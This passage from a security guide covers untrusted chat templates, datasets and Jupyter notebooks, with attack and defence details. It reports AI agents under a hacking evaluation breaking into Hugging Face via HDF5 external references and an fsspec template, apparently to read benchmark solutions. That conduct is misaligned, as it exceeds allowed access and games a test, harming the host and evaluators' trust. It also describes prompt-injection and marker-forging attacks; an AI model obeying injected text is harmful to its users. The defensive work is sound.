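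|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Encoding the markers as ordinary text made the attack much less successful on three of the four models. It also made the prompt longer, so the researchers tried adding the same number of extra tokens elsewhere while leaving the reserved markers in place. That changed the success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. They suggest that models learn to treat a reserved marker as the start of a new message because, in training, it appears only where one begins.

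Qwen3-8B relied more on the wording. It normally reasons in text before it acts, and when the researchers turned this reasoning off, the attack with ordinary tokens succeeded in only 35.8% of cases. When it could reason, the model had apparently inferred from the characters alone that a new message had begun.

### What ordinary tokens leave open

Encoding outside text separately, with no reserved tokens available, prevents any message from producing a real marker. The `split_special_tokens` setting only partly prevents this, because it affects only the markers that a model's configuration declares "special". Zhan and colleagues found that 33 of the 67 distinct configurations used by the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face do not declare the markers around tool calls and their results special. Those 33 configurations cover 255 of the models. This omission matters because agents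 receive much of their outside text as tool results.

Zhan and colleagues cover them by encoding outside text with a copy of the tokenizer that can't recognise any markers. This needs no retraining, but the program must track which parts of the prompt came from outside. Developers building such a tokenizer can easily get it wrong. One shortcut looks correct when tested on markers but also deletes leading spaces and emoji from ordinary messages.

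None of this stops the model from acting on text that resembles a marker. When the researchers searched for alternative spellings, the best one brought the attack to within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of its original success rate, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% without the defence. The large drops in the table therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Llama also followed the instruction in about half of the cases with no markers at all, so a model may follow instructions in outside text even when every marker is intact.

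Escaping the markers' characters is less reliable than encoding the markers separately. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, a template language that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses for prompts. By default, Handlebars escapes values for use in web pages. This rewrites angle brackets, which many models' markers contain, but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs of Markdown headings.

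In Rashidi's tests with GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of one attack that used angle-bracket markers from 56% to 12%. Attacks that used role names followed by a colon always succeeded, with or without escaping. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack either way. Whether escaping helps depends on the punctuation a model's developers chose, and the protection is a side effect of a feature meant for web pages.

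### Choosing how to render

A service that runs only a few models can do without a template language. For each model, its developers write a short function that adds the markers as numbers and encodes the messages between them, as in Mistral's example. The publisher's template never reaches an interpreter, so it can't run code, and outside text can't forge markers if the encoder can't produce them from that text. The developers have to write and test a new function for every model they add, since a small error in the markers can make a model noticeably worse without causing an error message.

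A simpler template language suits prompts that only need a few values inserted, if it can do nothing else. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, offers a format based on Python's f-strings, with no loops or conditions. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106* reports that untrusted templates in this format could still use attribute access to reach Python's internals and read confidential settings. According to GCVE, the developers fixed this and also hardened two other formats, Jinja2 and the much simpler Mustache. In April 2026 CIRCL listed a further flaw because the checks on f-string templates were still incomplete. A language with few features can still be dangerous if its expressions can reach any object. Simple languages also don't help with existing chat templates, which need Jinja2's loops and conditions.

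The sandbox is the practical choice for a program that has to accept any model from a hub. The program should use the immutable version in an up-to-date copy of Jinja2, with time and memory limits to contain what the sandbox still allows. It could also render the template outside Python. Docs.rs' *hf chat template* documents a library that does this in Rust, where a template has no Python objects to access. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the template can still loop and still writes the prompt.

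A list of reviewed templates works well for most other users. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, for example, mentions that the company's training library, TRL, comes with its own set. If the developer picks the template and the program ignores the one in the model file, the publisher can't influence which template runs. If the program instead picks from the list according to a name in the file, the publisher can still influence the choice, but the worst likely result is a badly formatted prompt.

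Reviewing a chat template is much easier than reviewing a model's Python code. In transformers, a user can print the tokenizer's `chat_template` attribute without rendering it. Most of the template should be loops over messages, checks on roles, and markers. Names with double underscores, which usually refer to Python's internals, don't belong there, and neither do long strings of encoded text. Sentences addressed to the model need a closer look, although some publishers include default instructions for good reasons. After the review, the user should save a copy and have the program use it, so that later changes to the repository don't replace the reviewed template.

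Marker handling needs a separate test. A developer can encode a user message with and without the model's end marker typed into it, and count how often the marker's token ID appears each time. If the count is higher with the typed marker, the tokenizer is accepting markers from users. The developer should repeat the test with a tool result and the tool markers, on the server that will run the model, because the server may encode messages differently from the library on the developer's laptop.

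## Loading a dataset from a public hub

A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. Most datasets are essentially tables, which need no code. But for years, many datasets on Hugging Face came with a Python program, called a dataset script, that built the table on the user's machine. Hugging Face ended support for these scripts in July 2025. A year later, intruders used a data file and a configuration file to break into the company's servers.

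### Why datasets came with Python scripts

CoNLL-2003 is a well-known collection of news sentences in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. Its files put each word on its own line, followed by labels, with a blank line after each sentence. With only the label for names, an invented sentence looks like this:

```
Marie B-PER
visited O
Vienna B-LOC
```

`B-PER` marks the start of a person's name, `B-LOC` the start of a place name, and `O` a word outside any name. A training program needs one row per sentence, with a list of words and a list of labels. When a user called `load_dataset("conll2003")`, Hugging Face's datasets library downloaded and ran the dataset's script, `conll2003.py`, which fetched the original files and used a short loop to convert their lines into rows.

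Other collections came as XML, folders of images or spreadsheets with odd column names, and a script could handle any of them. Scripts also let people share a dataset they weren't allowed to republish, because the script could download the files from the original site. But the script ran with the user's full permissions and could do anything else a Python program can do.

The library later required users to set `trust_remote_code=True` before it would run a script. As with models, this setting allows the script to run but doesn't restrict what it does.

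A permission setting works for people deciding about their own machines, but not for a website. Hugging Face's dataset viewer shows a dataset's first rows on its page, so the company's servers have to open the dataset before any visitor has decided to trust it. Hugging Face explained in a forum reply, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, that it had disabled the viewer for datasets with a script because "some people were abusing it". It advised publishers to remove the script, switch to a supported format such as CSV or Parquet, and upload the data with the library's `push_to_hub` function.

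### What broke when scripts went away

Version 4.0.0 of the datasets library, released in July 2025, removed support for dataset scripts, along with the `trust_remote_code` setting, so old tutorials that relied on scripts stopped working. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user who tried to load the dataset "the basic way I learned" got the error "Dataset scripts are no longer supported, but found conll2003.py".

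The reply in the thread suggested either loading `lhoestq/conll2003`, a copy without a script from the account of one of the library's developers, or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Both fix the error, but downgrading also restores the library's ability to run dataset scripts, which the new version had removed, for every dataset the user loads with it.

The error trace in the thread also shows that the library checks for a script before it looks for data files. A leftover script can therefore prevent a repository with valid Parquet files from loading until the publisher deletes the script.

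Parquet is a table format that stores each column's values together and describes the columns and their types at the end of the file. The sentence about Marie becomes a row with two finished lists, so nobody has to run the loop again. Hugging Face could drop remote code for datasets because a table's rows usually come out the same on every machine, so one person can compute them in advance. It could not do the same for models, because a new architecture is a calculation that has to run on the user's own input. The datasets most affected are those whose licence forbids republishing the rows and those whose scripts generated new examples each time.

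Converting an old dataset means running its script once more, with version 3.6.0 or earlier:

```
from datasets import load_dataset

data = load_dataset("old-dataset", trust_remote_code=True)
for split, rows in data.items():
    rows.to_parquet(f"{split}.parquet")
```

A split is a part of the dataset with its own purpose, such as training or testing. The code should run in an isolated process, for the same reason as the conversion of a pickle file. However, many scripts need the network to fetch the original files, so blocking all connections may make the conversion fail. The user can instead allow connections only to the site that hosts them.

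Calling `push_to_hub` in the same process as the script is convenient but unwise if the script came from a stranger, because it could steal the access token needed for uploading. It is safer to write the Parquet files to disk, copy them to a separate environment and upload them from there. Before uploading, the user should compare the number of rows with the dataset's description and read a sample, since the script determined what the files contain.

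For users of version 4.0.0 or later, the removal closes the security gap that scripts created. But a dataset repository can still contain a configuration that specifies where the data is and how a loader should read it. The intruders of July 2026 used a loader that follows such a configuration.

### Two accounts of the July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they carried out the intrusion, apparently to find the solutions to the test. Hugging Face has given two different descriptions of how they got in.

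Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) named two "code-execution paths" in the software that processes datasets: a remote-code dataset loader and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. This suggested that something like dataset scripts still ran on the servers a year after the library had dropped them.

The later account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared on 27 July. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), places both flaws in a single loader that followed directions in a dataset's configuration. One flaw let an HDF5 file specify local files on the server as the location of its contents. The other let a Jinja2 template run code. The summary doesn't mention a remote-code loader.

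The later account is more likely to be right. Hugging Face published the first one three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still assessing the damage. OpenAI's technical report, which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's side, also describes the HDF5 file and the template. The difference matters to anyone who runs a similar service, because a ban on remote code would have blocked one of the two routes as first described, but according to the later account that route needed no code.

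### An array stored in another file

HDF5 is a format for scientific data, which the non-profit HDF Group maintains. A file can hold many named arrays, and an array's numbers don't have to be in the same file as its description. The HDF Group calls this feature external raw storage. Here is how an invented weather file might describe the same array in the two ways:

| Entry | Ordinary array | Array with external storage |
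|---|---|---|
| Name | `temperature` | `temperature` |
| Type | Whole numbers from 0 to 255 | Whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
| Length | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Where the numbers are | In this file, from byte 2,048 | In `station7.raw`, from byte 0 |

The feature is useful if an instrument has already written huge raw files that nobody wants to copy. But the HDF5 library can't check whether `station7.raw` contains temperatures, and it can read any file as an array of small whole numbers. If the file contains the text `Hi`, the array contains 72 and 105, which the recipient can turn back into letters.

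On 11 July, according to OpenAI, one of its agents published a dataset whose HDF5 file pointed to files on the machine that would process it. A worker process that prepares previews opened the dataset, read the local files with its own permissions, and returned their contents as the dataset's first rows.

One of those files held the worker's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Linux lets a process read them as if they were a file. Developers often use environment variables to pass passwords and access tokens, and those of Hugging Face's worker included credentials for the production system. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the same technique also exposed the worker's source code.

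The uploaded file contained a path, the library opened the file at that path, and the preview displayed its contents as it would for any dataset. None of these steps ran code chosen by the uploader. Most of the earlier cases required an input that named a function or contained an expression. Here a path was enough, because the worker had permission to open files that the uploader couldn't. Safetensors prevents this because its offsets refer only to bytes within the same file.

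Elastic, a security company, reports that the agent first tried to make the dataset loader fetch credentials from an internal network address, but failed because the loader accepted only addresses on an approved list. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the list covered remote addresses but not paths on the local disk.

### Whether HDF5 was at fault

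The HDF Group has objected to calling the incident a vulnerability in HDF5. Its *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* corrects a talk at the Black Hat security conference that blamed the way HDF5 parses datasets. HDF5's external storage feature has existed since version 1.0.0 and worked as documented. The group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* calls the case a confused deputy problem, with Hugging Face's service as the deputy.

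That is correct about external storage, but it leaves every service that accepts HDF5 files to decide for itself whether to allow the feature. Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, concedes that "working as designed" doesn't resolve the issue. He wants HDF5 to offer a mode for untrusted files that makes access to anything outside the file visible and turns it off by default.

OpenAI also reports a separate technique, used the same day, in which an HDF5 file made a worker return a small piece of its memory from beyond the data it was supposed to read. That does look like a parser bug, and disabling external storage wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

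### An offset that contained a template

The route to running code went through fsspec, a Python library that lets programs read files in the same way wherever they are stored. One of its features takes a list of references and presents pieces of other files as if they were files themselves. Each reference gives a location, an offset and a length. Long lists are tedious to write, so fsspec also accepts a pattern that stands for many references:

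```
{"url": "measurements.bin", "offset": "{{ i * 1000 }}", "length": "1000"}
```

As `i` counts up from 0, the pieces start at byte 0, byte 1,000, byte 2,000 and so on. The library works out these offsets by passing the text to Jinja2, a template engine. The third configuration file at the start of the report also relied on a template engine.

Hugging Face's loader accepted such a list from an uploaded dataset and evaluated it without a sandbox, so an expression in the offset could run commands on the worker. OpenAI dates the first such command to 11 July, after the agents had used the file read to obtain credentials and source code. The source code may well have helped them find the template flaw. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 workers.

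Both flaws come from features with the reasonable purpose of describing data without copying it. A reference gives the data's location, and a formula generates references when people need thousands of them. Neither feature depends on Python scripts, so removing scripts from the library left both in place.

### Scale, losses and repairs

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, usually rounded to 17,600, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. They run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze gives the count for each day:

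| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These figures cover the whole campaign, including preparations on other companies' machines, so they are not a count of malicious datasets or of commands run at Hugging Face. The busiest day was the day both loader flaws came into use. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. A human attacker might have given up when the loader rejected the internal address, but the agents could keep trying other paths.

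According to the summary in Schneier, the intruders accessed five datasets and no other customer content. The datasets' names and files suggest that they held challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The intruders also read records of search queries sent to the dataset server. Hugging Face found no changes to public models or datasets.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had closed the code-execution paths, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules for what may start on its clusters and improved its alerts. Heber adds that the company changed how its own software handles external references in HDF5 files, not the HDF5 library itself. This change closes the gap if the loader now refuses every external reference, but only narrows it if the loader still follows references to approved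 folders.

### Running a service that opens strangers' datasets

Anyone who builds a dataset viewer, a converter or a training service that accepts uploads faces the same problem as Hugging Face. Four measures would each have changed the course of the July intrusion:

| Measure | Effect on the HDF5 file | Effect on the template |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only passive formats | The service rejects it | The service rejects the list of references |
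| Switch off external references | The worker reads no local files | None, if the loader evaluates the list before rejecting it |
| Evaluate nothing | None | The offset isn't a whole number, so loading stops |
| Give workers no credentials and no open network access | The preview shows local files, but no secrets | The code runs, but has little to steal and few ways out |

Files in a passive format contain only values and a description of how they are laid out. CSV and Parquet are the usual choices for tables. The service should choose the parser from its own short list and reject any file that the parser can't read, whatever the file's extension. Scientists with HDF5 data then have to convert it before uploading, which is a real burden for large archives. However, the service can remove the HDF5 library from its workers, so bugs in that library, such as the one that exposed memory, no longer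 affect it.

Whether a format is passive depends on the program that reads it. A data loader treats a CSV cell that begins with an equals sign as plain text, but a spreadsheet program may treat it as a formula. Even Parquet's specification has an optional field for the path of another file that holds a column's data, so it is worth checking that the parser ignores or rejects the field.

Some services can't avoid HDF5. The HDF Group advises them to reject external storage unless they need it, to list a file's references without following them, and to limit which files the reader can open. In h5py, the usual Python library for HDF5, an array's `external` property gives the names of any outside files. Other features need the same treatment:

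- External links point to an object in another HDF5 file.
- Virtual datasets assemble one array from parts of several files.
- Plugins are pieces of code, often for decompression, that the library loads from the local machine when a file calls for them.

Plugins are the most similar to the approved lists in earlier sections, because the file selects code that somebody has installed. Archives are also worth checking, since a tar file can contain a link to a path outside the archive.

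The service can avoid evaluating anything in a configuration by accepting only numbers, names and lists, and checking their types before passing them to other software. Publishers can still run formulas on their own machines and upload the resulting list of offsets, which is longer than the formula but needs no template engine. If fsspec or a similar library can expand patterns, the service should turn that feature off or refuse files that use it. As with Jupyter Enterprise Gateway, a sandbox would be the wrong tool, because an offset only needs to be a whole number.

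Running workers without credentials is the only one of these measures that still helps when all the others have failed. In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) compares a service that processes outside data to a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests code, and argues that both need the same controls. In practice, a separate program holds the credentials, fetches the dataset and passes it to the worker. The worker returns the rows and then shuts down, so nothing it picked up from one dataset can affect the next. The program that collects the rows must treat them as untrusted too.

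Removing passwords from the environment variables isn't enough, because cloud machines can usually request credentials from a metadata service, an internal address that responds to any process able to reach it. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked its workers from that service only after the intrusion.

Blocking suspicious websites isn't enough either. According to OpenAI, the compromised workers received their orders through a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site that no blocklist would include. A worker that gets its input from another program needs no outgoing connections.

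A developer can test most of this with two harmless uploads. The first is an HDF5 file whose array is stored in a separate file of dummy numbers, which the developer has already placed on the worker. If the preview shows those numbers, the service follows external references. The second is a configuration with `{{ 1 + 1 }}` in a text field. If the preview shows 2, the service evaluates templates. The developer should repeat both tests after every update of the libraries involved, because new versions may add support for formats the developer never meant to accept.

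### Loading a dataset on one's own machine

Someone who only wants to use a dataset installs version 4.0.0 or later of the `datasets` library and looks in the repository for Parquet or CSV files. A Python file named after the dataset, or instructions to set `trust_remote_code=True`, means the publisher relied on a loading script. The easiest solution is then to use a copy without a script, provided the user has reason to trust whoever made it.

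External references are less dangerous on a laptop than on a server, but they can still leak private data. An HDF5 file from a stranger can make the library read one of the user's private files into an array. This is harmless as long as the array stays on that machine, but the data leaks if the user publishes the processed dataset or sends it to a shared training cluster. Checking the file for external references before converting it takes a minute and prevents this.

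## Opening a notebook with saved outputs

People often open a stranger's Jupyter notebook just to read it. Opening it displays the file's saved outputs in a web page that can also run code with the user's permissions.

### What a notebook file holds

A notebook is a JSON file that consists mainly of a list of cells. According to Jupyter's *The Notebook file format*, a code cell holds source code and a list of saved outputs, a Markdown cell holds formatted text, and a raw cell holds material for export to other formats. Markdown cells and outputs can include HTML, which can contain JavaScript for the browser to run.

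A notebook can store one output in several forms, each labelled with its type. Here is an entry for a small table of results:

```
{
  "output_type": "display_data",
  "data": {
    "text/plain": "layers  accuracy\n12      0.91",
    "text/html": "<table><tr><td>12</td><td>0.91</td></tr></table>"
  },
  "metadata": {}
}
```

JupyterLab, the usual program for working with notebooks, runs in the browser and has a renderer for each type of output it can display. Each renderer has a rank, and lower ranks take priority, according to JupyterLab's *Interface IRenderMimeRegistry*. HTML comes before plain text, so the browser shows the table. For untrusted outputs, JupyterLab considers only renderers marked "safe". The HTML renderer qualifies because a cleaned-up table is still useful, but the JavaScript renderer doesn't. According to comments in JupyterLab's code, reproduced by Tessl, some untrusted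 outputs may appear only as the message "Run cell to view output".

The notebook format doesn't require an output's plain-text and HTML forms to match each other or to come from the code above them. The file's author can type any output by hand, so the plain text can give an accuracy of 0.91 while the HTML contains a script. Reading only the plain text therefore doesn't reveal what the browser will show.

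### How an output can reach the kernel

When a user runs a cell, the page in the browser sends the code to the Jupyter server, which passes it to the kernel to run. The server accepts the request because the browser has already identified the user with a token or a cookie. A script in the page can send the same request, and the server will accept that too. If the page runs JavaScript from a saved output, that script can therefore make the kernel run Python with the user's full permissions, even if the user never ran a cell. This is cross-site scripting, in which an outsider's script runs inside a site where the user is logged in.

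Browsers normally prevent a script from reading pages from a different origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. But JupyterLab puts outputs in the same page as its menus and buttons. In *Securing Notebooks*, Kelley demonstrates this with an output that turns the whole JupyterLab interface olive by setting the background colour.

Other programs on the same origin create the same risk. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-23528* (2026) describes a flaw in the dashboard of Dask, a library that spreads work over several machines. If a user ran the dashboard behind JupyterLab's proxy, clicking a malicious link could run code in the kernel. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* therefore forbids services on the hub's domain from showing one user's HTML to another unless the service sanitises or sandboxes it.

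### Jupyter's trust model

Jupyter's security model is meant to stop code from running just because a user has opened a notebook that someone else wrote. It doesn't limit what the notebook can do once the user runs it.

When a user runs and saves a notebook, the Jupyter server computes a signature from the file's contents and a secret key. It stores the signature in a database that only this user can write to. The next time the user opens the notebook, the server computes the signature again and looks for a match in the database.

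| Content of the file | No matching signature | Matching signature |
|---|---|---|
| HTML in a saved output | Sanitised | Shown in full |
| JavaScript in a saved output | Not run | Run |
| HTML or JavaScript in a Markdown cell | Sanitised | Sanitised |

Sanitising removes scripts and other risky parts of the HTML and keeps the ordinary formatting.

Suppose Ben receives a notebook from Anna with three outputs. His database has no signature for it, so all three are untrusted. He runs the first two cells, and Jupyter trusts their new outputs at once. But the third output is still Anna's, so Jupyter stores no signature when he saves the file. The next time he opens it, all three outputs are untrusted, including his own two. If he also runs the third cell or clears its output before saving, the whole notebook becomes trusted.

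Trusting a cell's output once Ben has run the cell is reasonable, because the code has already run with his permissions and a script in the output could do little more. This reasoning fails if harmless code displays outside material. If Ben writes a cell that downloads a stranger's web page and displays it as HTML, Jupyter trusts the page as if Ben had written it.

The menu item "Trust Notebook" and the command `jupyter trust` sign the current version of the file without running or checking anything. Scripts in any of its saved outputs can then run in the page, where they can use the kernel. Jupyter offers this option for notebooks that take too long to run again or need software the user doesn't have, so the user can't easily reproduce and check their outputs.

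This trust model is inconvenient for teams because each member has a different key, so a shared notebook arrives untrusted every time. Members can rerun the notebook, mark it as trusted manually, or share one signature database, in which case everyone trusts whatever any of them has run or approved.

Refusing to run an unsigned notebook's JavaScript outputs stops the code in them from executing. HTML outputs are still displayed, but only after a sanitiser filters them. Together, these measures reduce the risk that opening the notebook will run code saved in its outputs, and how much they reduce it depends on the sanitiser.

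### What got past the sanitiser

The sanitiser has failed several times:

| Flaw | What got through | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-32797 | The destination of an HTML form | JupyterLab 1.2.21, 2.2.10, 2.3.2, 3.0.17, 3.1.4 |
| CVE-2021-32798 | Scripts that an outdated sanitiser missed | Notebook 5.7.11, 6.4.1 |
| CVE-2024-43805 | Names attached to HTML elements | JupyterLab 3.6.8, 4.2.5; Notebook 7.2.2 |
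| CVE-2026-42557 and CVE-2026-40171 | Buttons that name a JupyterLab command | JupyterLab 4.5.7; Notebook 7.5.6 |

Two flaws from 2021 let an untrusted notebook run code when a user opened it. The first was in JupyterLab, which failed to check one attribute of HTML forms, according to OSV's *GHSA-4952-p58q-6crx* (2021). ecosyste.ms' *JupyterLab* credits its discovery to Guillaume Jeanne of Google. The second affected Jupyter Notebook, a simpler program. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-32798*, Notebook used a deprecated version of the sanitiser Google Caja, and a way to bypass Caja was already public.

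A notebook could exploit the 2024 flaw without containing a script. Browsers let a page's scripts refer to named HTML elements as if they were variables, so an element with the right name can replace a value that the page's own code uses. This is called DOM clobbering, and like some attacks on a computer's memory, it relies on code that is already there. Debian's *CVE-2024-43805* reports that a malicious Markdown cell could read any data the user could and send requests as the user. JupyterLab now removes the `id` and `name` attributes from Markdown. JupyterLab's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* mentions a setting that allows them again, but advises against it for untrusted sources.

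The 2026 flaws came from a feature that lets authors put buttons in their text to run JupyterLab commands, such as opening the help page. The sanitiser deliberately let these buttons through. OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026) reports that JupyterLab then ran the named command without checking whether the button belonged to its own interface. A saved output could therefore show a button that looked like a normal control, and one click could run code in a kernel or delete files. The user might notice the code running but could miss the deletion.

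OSV's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9* (2026) describes a related attack, reported by Daniel Teixeira of NVIDIA's AI Red Team, in which a click could expose the user's token. Anyone with the token can read and change files, run code and open a terminal.

Like the configuration file that names an optimiser, these buttons contained no code, only a name that another component looked up and acted on. Jupyter's developers fixed both flaws in spring 2026 and added a switch that turns the feature off. An administrator can set it in JupyterLab's `overrides.json`:

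```
{
  "@jupyterlab/apputils-extension:sanitizer": {
    "allowCommandLinker": false
  }
}
```

People who open strangers' notebooks have little reason to leave this feature on. They also need a newer version of JupyterLab than the table lists, because versions 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 fixed two more flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026) describes an image that could run code on the server if the user opened it in a new browser tab, and OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) describes a settings file with a similar effect. Neither flaw involved saved outputs, but both let a script do whatever JupyterLab's own page could do.

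### Putting outputs on a separate origin

A web page can display another page inside itself using an iframe. If the iframe has a different origin, the browser stops its scripts from reading the surrounding page or using that page's access to the server. A notebook service can therefore let outputs run JavaScript in such an iframe without giving them access to the kernel.

Google's hosted notebook service, Colab, puts each output area in its own iframe. A browser log from 2022, reposted by Lightrun, shows one of these frames on a separate host under `googleusercontent.com`, away from the site where users are logged in. Observable, another notebook service, runs all of a notebook's code in a sandboxed iframe on a domain specific to each user. One separate domain shared by all users would protect the service, but it would not protect users' content from other users' content. Google (2023) describes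 a stricter design for its products in general that gives each piece of content its own random subdomain.

Kelley's nteract, a desktop notebook program, gives its iframes an origin that matches no other page. This depends on leaving out the `allow-same-origin` permission, and nteract's developers use an automated test to check that nobody has added it. The Jupyter file format also has an `isolated` flag for requesting an iframe, but the file's author sets it, so it can't protect anyone from that author.

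JupyterLab's developers have resisted iframes because they would break other features. Watters (2019) asked for them in *A modest proposal*, mainly so that one faulty notebook couldn't freeze the others. Afshin Darian replied that users can't drag things into an iframe and that extensions can't easily interact with its contents. William Stein, who develops the notebook service CoCalc, added that Colab performs poorly with 500 visible outputs because each iframe has to load its own code. Pete Blois, who maintained Colab's iframes, defended them as a security measure but said they wouldn't solve Watters's problem, since an endless loop in an iframe can still freeze the page.

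Using a separate origin can also block legitimate content. According to xOpat's *Collab notebook deployment*, the xOpat image viewer needs a cookie from a different domain when it runs in Colab, so it fails in browsers that refuse such cookies, as Safari does by default.

Isolation by origin limits the damage a script can do, but the script still runs, so it can display a fake login form inside its frame and may be able to contact other websites. Interactive outputs also have to exchange messages with the surrounding page, which must check each one. The isolation can also fail. marimo's *Security* reports that rendered Markdown in molab, the company's hosted notebook service, could escape the iframe and run code in the surrounding page. marimo fixed this in October 2025.

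### Steps for a notebook from someone else

The safest way to start is to read the notebook without a Jupyter server. A text editor works, although JSON is tedious to read and images appear as long strings of characters. A static viewer is easier to use, but interactive charts usually don't work in it. One such viewer, jupyter-kit, shows code as plain text, sanitises outputs and runs nothing by default, according to its *Security model*. A bug in a viewer's sanitiser could still let a script through, but the script would have no kernel to run code in. The remaining risk is to the user's account on the viewer's site, so a site where the user has no valuable account is safer. Exporting the notebook through a running Jupyter server is less safe than either method, because some configurations run the code during the export.

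If the code looks worth trying, the next step is to remove the saved outputs before opening the file in Jupyter. This script does so without running any cells:

```
import nbformat

nb = nbformat.read("received.ipynb", as_version=4)
for cell in nb.cells:
    if cell.cell_type == "code":
        cell.outputs = []
        cell.execution_count = None
nbformat.write(nb, "stripped.ipynb")
```

This removes the risk from saved outputs, because the new file has none. Markdown cells remain, and both the 2024 flaw and the command buttons worked in Markdown. The user also loses the author's results, so the original is worth keeping for comparison. Authors who use Colab can spare readers this step with a setting that omits outputs from the saved file.

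The user can then open the stripped copy in an up-to-date JupyterLab, with command buttons turned off and without choosing "Trust Notebook". Someone who needs the original outputs can open the unstripped file the same way, but then relies more on the sanitiser and won't see outputs that need JavaScript. In either case, the user shouldn't click buttons or links inside the notebook.

None of this limits what code cells can do. Once the user runs one, the kernel executes it with the user's permissions, so a stranger's notebook should run in a container or on a separate machine without passwords or private files. The server and the kernel both need to run there, because a script in an output can use whatever the server can reach. A separate browser profile keeps the notebook's page from using the user's other logins. Setting this up takes time, and the user has to copy in any data the notebook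 needs and decide whether it may use the network to install packages.

marimo's own notebook program makes isolation easier. Its `--untrusted` option opens a notebook in a container with a temporary copy of the file, but users lose their changes unless they download the notebook before closing the session. marimo's notebooks are Python files, so a Jupyter notebook needs converting first.

### When a coding assistant reads the outputs

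A coding assistant that reads a notebook's outputs can also interpret them as instructions. The plain-text form of an output is harmless in a browser but can put the assistant at risk. A sanitiser removes scripts but leaves ordinary sentences, which are enough for prompt injection.

An assistant's exposure to hidden instructions depends on what its developers put into the prompt. In 2024 the security blog Embrace The Red reported that the prompt for Google's Colab AI included the notebook's code and the chat history but not the cells' outputs. Hidden instructions could therefore reach that model through a code comment but not through a saved output.

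Datalayer offers a server that gives other assistants more access, connecting them to Jupyter with the user's token so that they can read and edit notebooks and run code in kernels. If such an assistant follows an instruction in a stranger's saved output, it can run code even if the sanitiser has no flaw. Stripping the outputs first removes that text, but comments and Markdown cells can also contain instructions.

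## Giving outside text to a language model

A language model receives a notebook output, a web page or an email in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions. A request in the outside text can therefore affect what the model does next, even if the user wanted only a summary. Only training determines how much the markers between messages influence the model.

### An email that asks for a reply

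Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues give a harmless example in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024). They simulated an email assistant with Phi-3-medium, a language model from Microsoft. Its instructions allowed it to summarise emails and to send them at the user's request, but never to act on requests in the emails. They then asked it for a summary. In one email, Daniel, who was planning a team event, asked for an activity idea and an email confirming that his message had arrived. The model called the function for sending email to confirm this.

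Daniel wrote an ordinary request to a colleague, and the assistant carried it out against the developer's instructions. Like the visitor who searched for Fred's Pizza, he wasn't attacking anyone.

In a typical product, the developer's rules, the user's request and the email start as three separate texts. The table shows what still distinguishes the email from the other two at each stage.

| Stage | What sets the email apart |
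|---|---|
| The program collects the texts | Each text has a known source |
| The chat template joins them | Markers around each message |
| The tokenizer converts them to numbers | Reserved numbers for the markers, but not for the words |
| The model looks up an embedding for each token | Nothing in the words' own embeddings |
| The model's layers process the sequence | Whatever the model infers from markers, position and wording |
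| The program receives a request to send an email | Nothing, since the request looks the same whoever prompted it |

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The word "send" has the same embedding whether the developer, the user or Daniel wrote it. The model's layers then update these numbers through attention, a calculation in which each position takes in a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. A good summary would mention Daniel's request, so his sentence has to receive some weight. But the same information can make the model more likely to call the email function.

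A boundary could exist at several of these stages. The model could carry a label for each token's source through every layer, with a fixed rule that outside tokens never affect the choice of a tool. Or the program that receives the model's output could refuse to send emails during a task that only needs a summary. The simulated assistant had neither and relied on a sentence in its instructions.

What the assistant should do with a text depends on the user's request as well as the text's source. If the user had asked the assistant to deal with Daniel's email, sending the confirmation would have been correct. The email would be identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the email can't distinguish them.

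### From GPT-3 to instructions in web pages

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence but followed an instruction inside it instead. The next day Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He hoped developers would one day be able to pass instructions and data to a model as separate parameters, as they do with parameterised database queries.

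A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted instructions and data separately but still followed instructions in the data. Separate slots in an interface don't help if the model processes both texts in the same way. In April 2023 Willison added that his idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he had written that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection.

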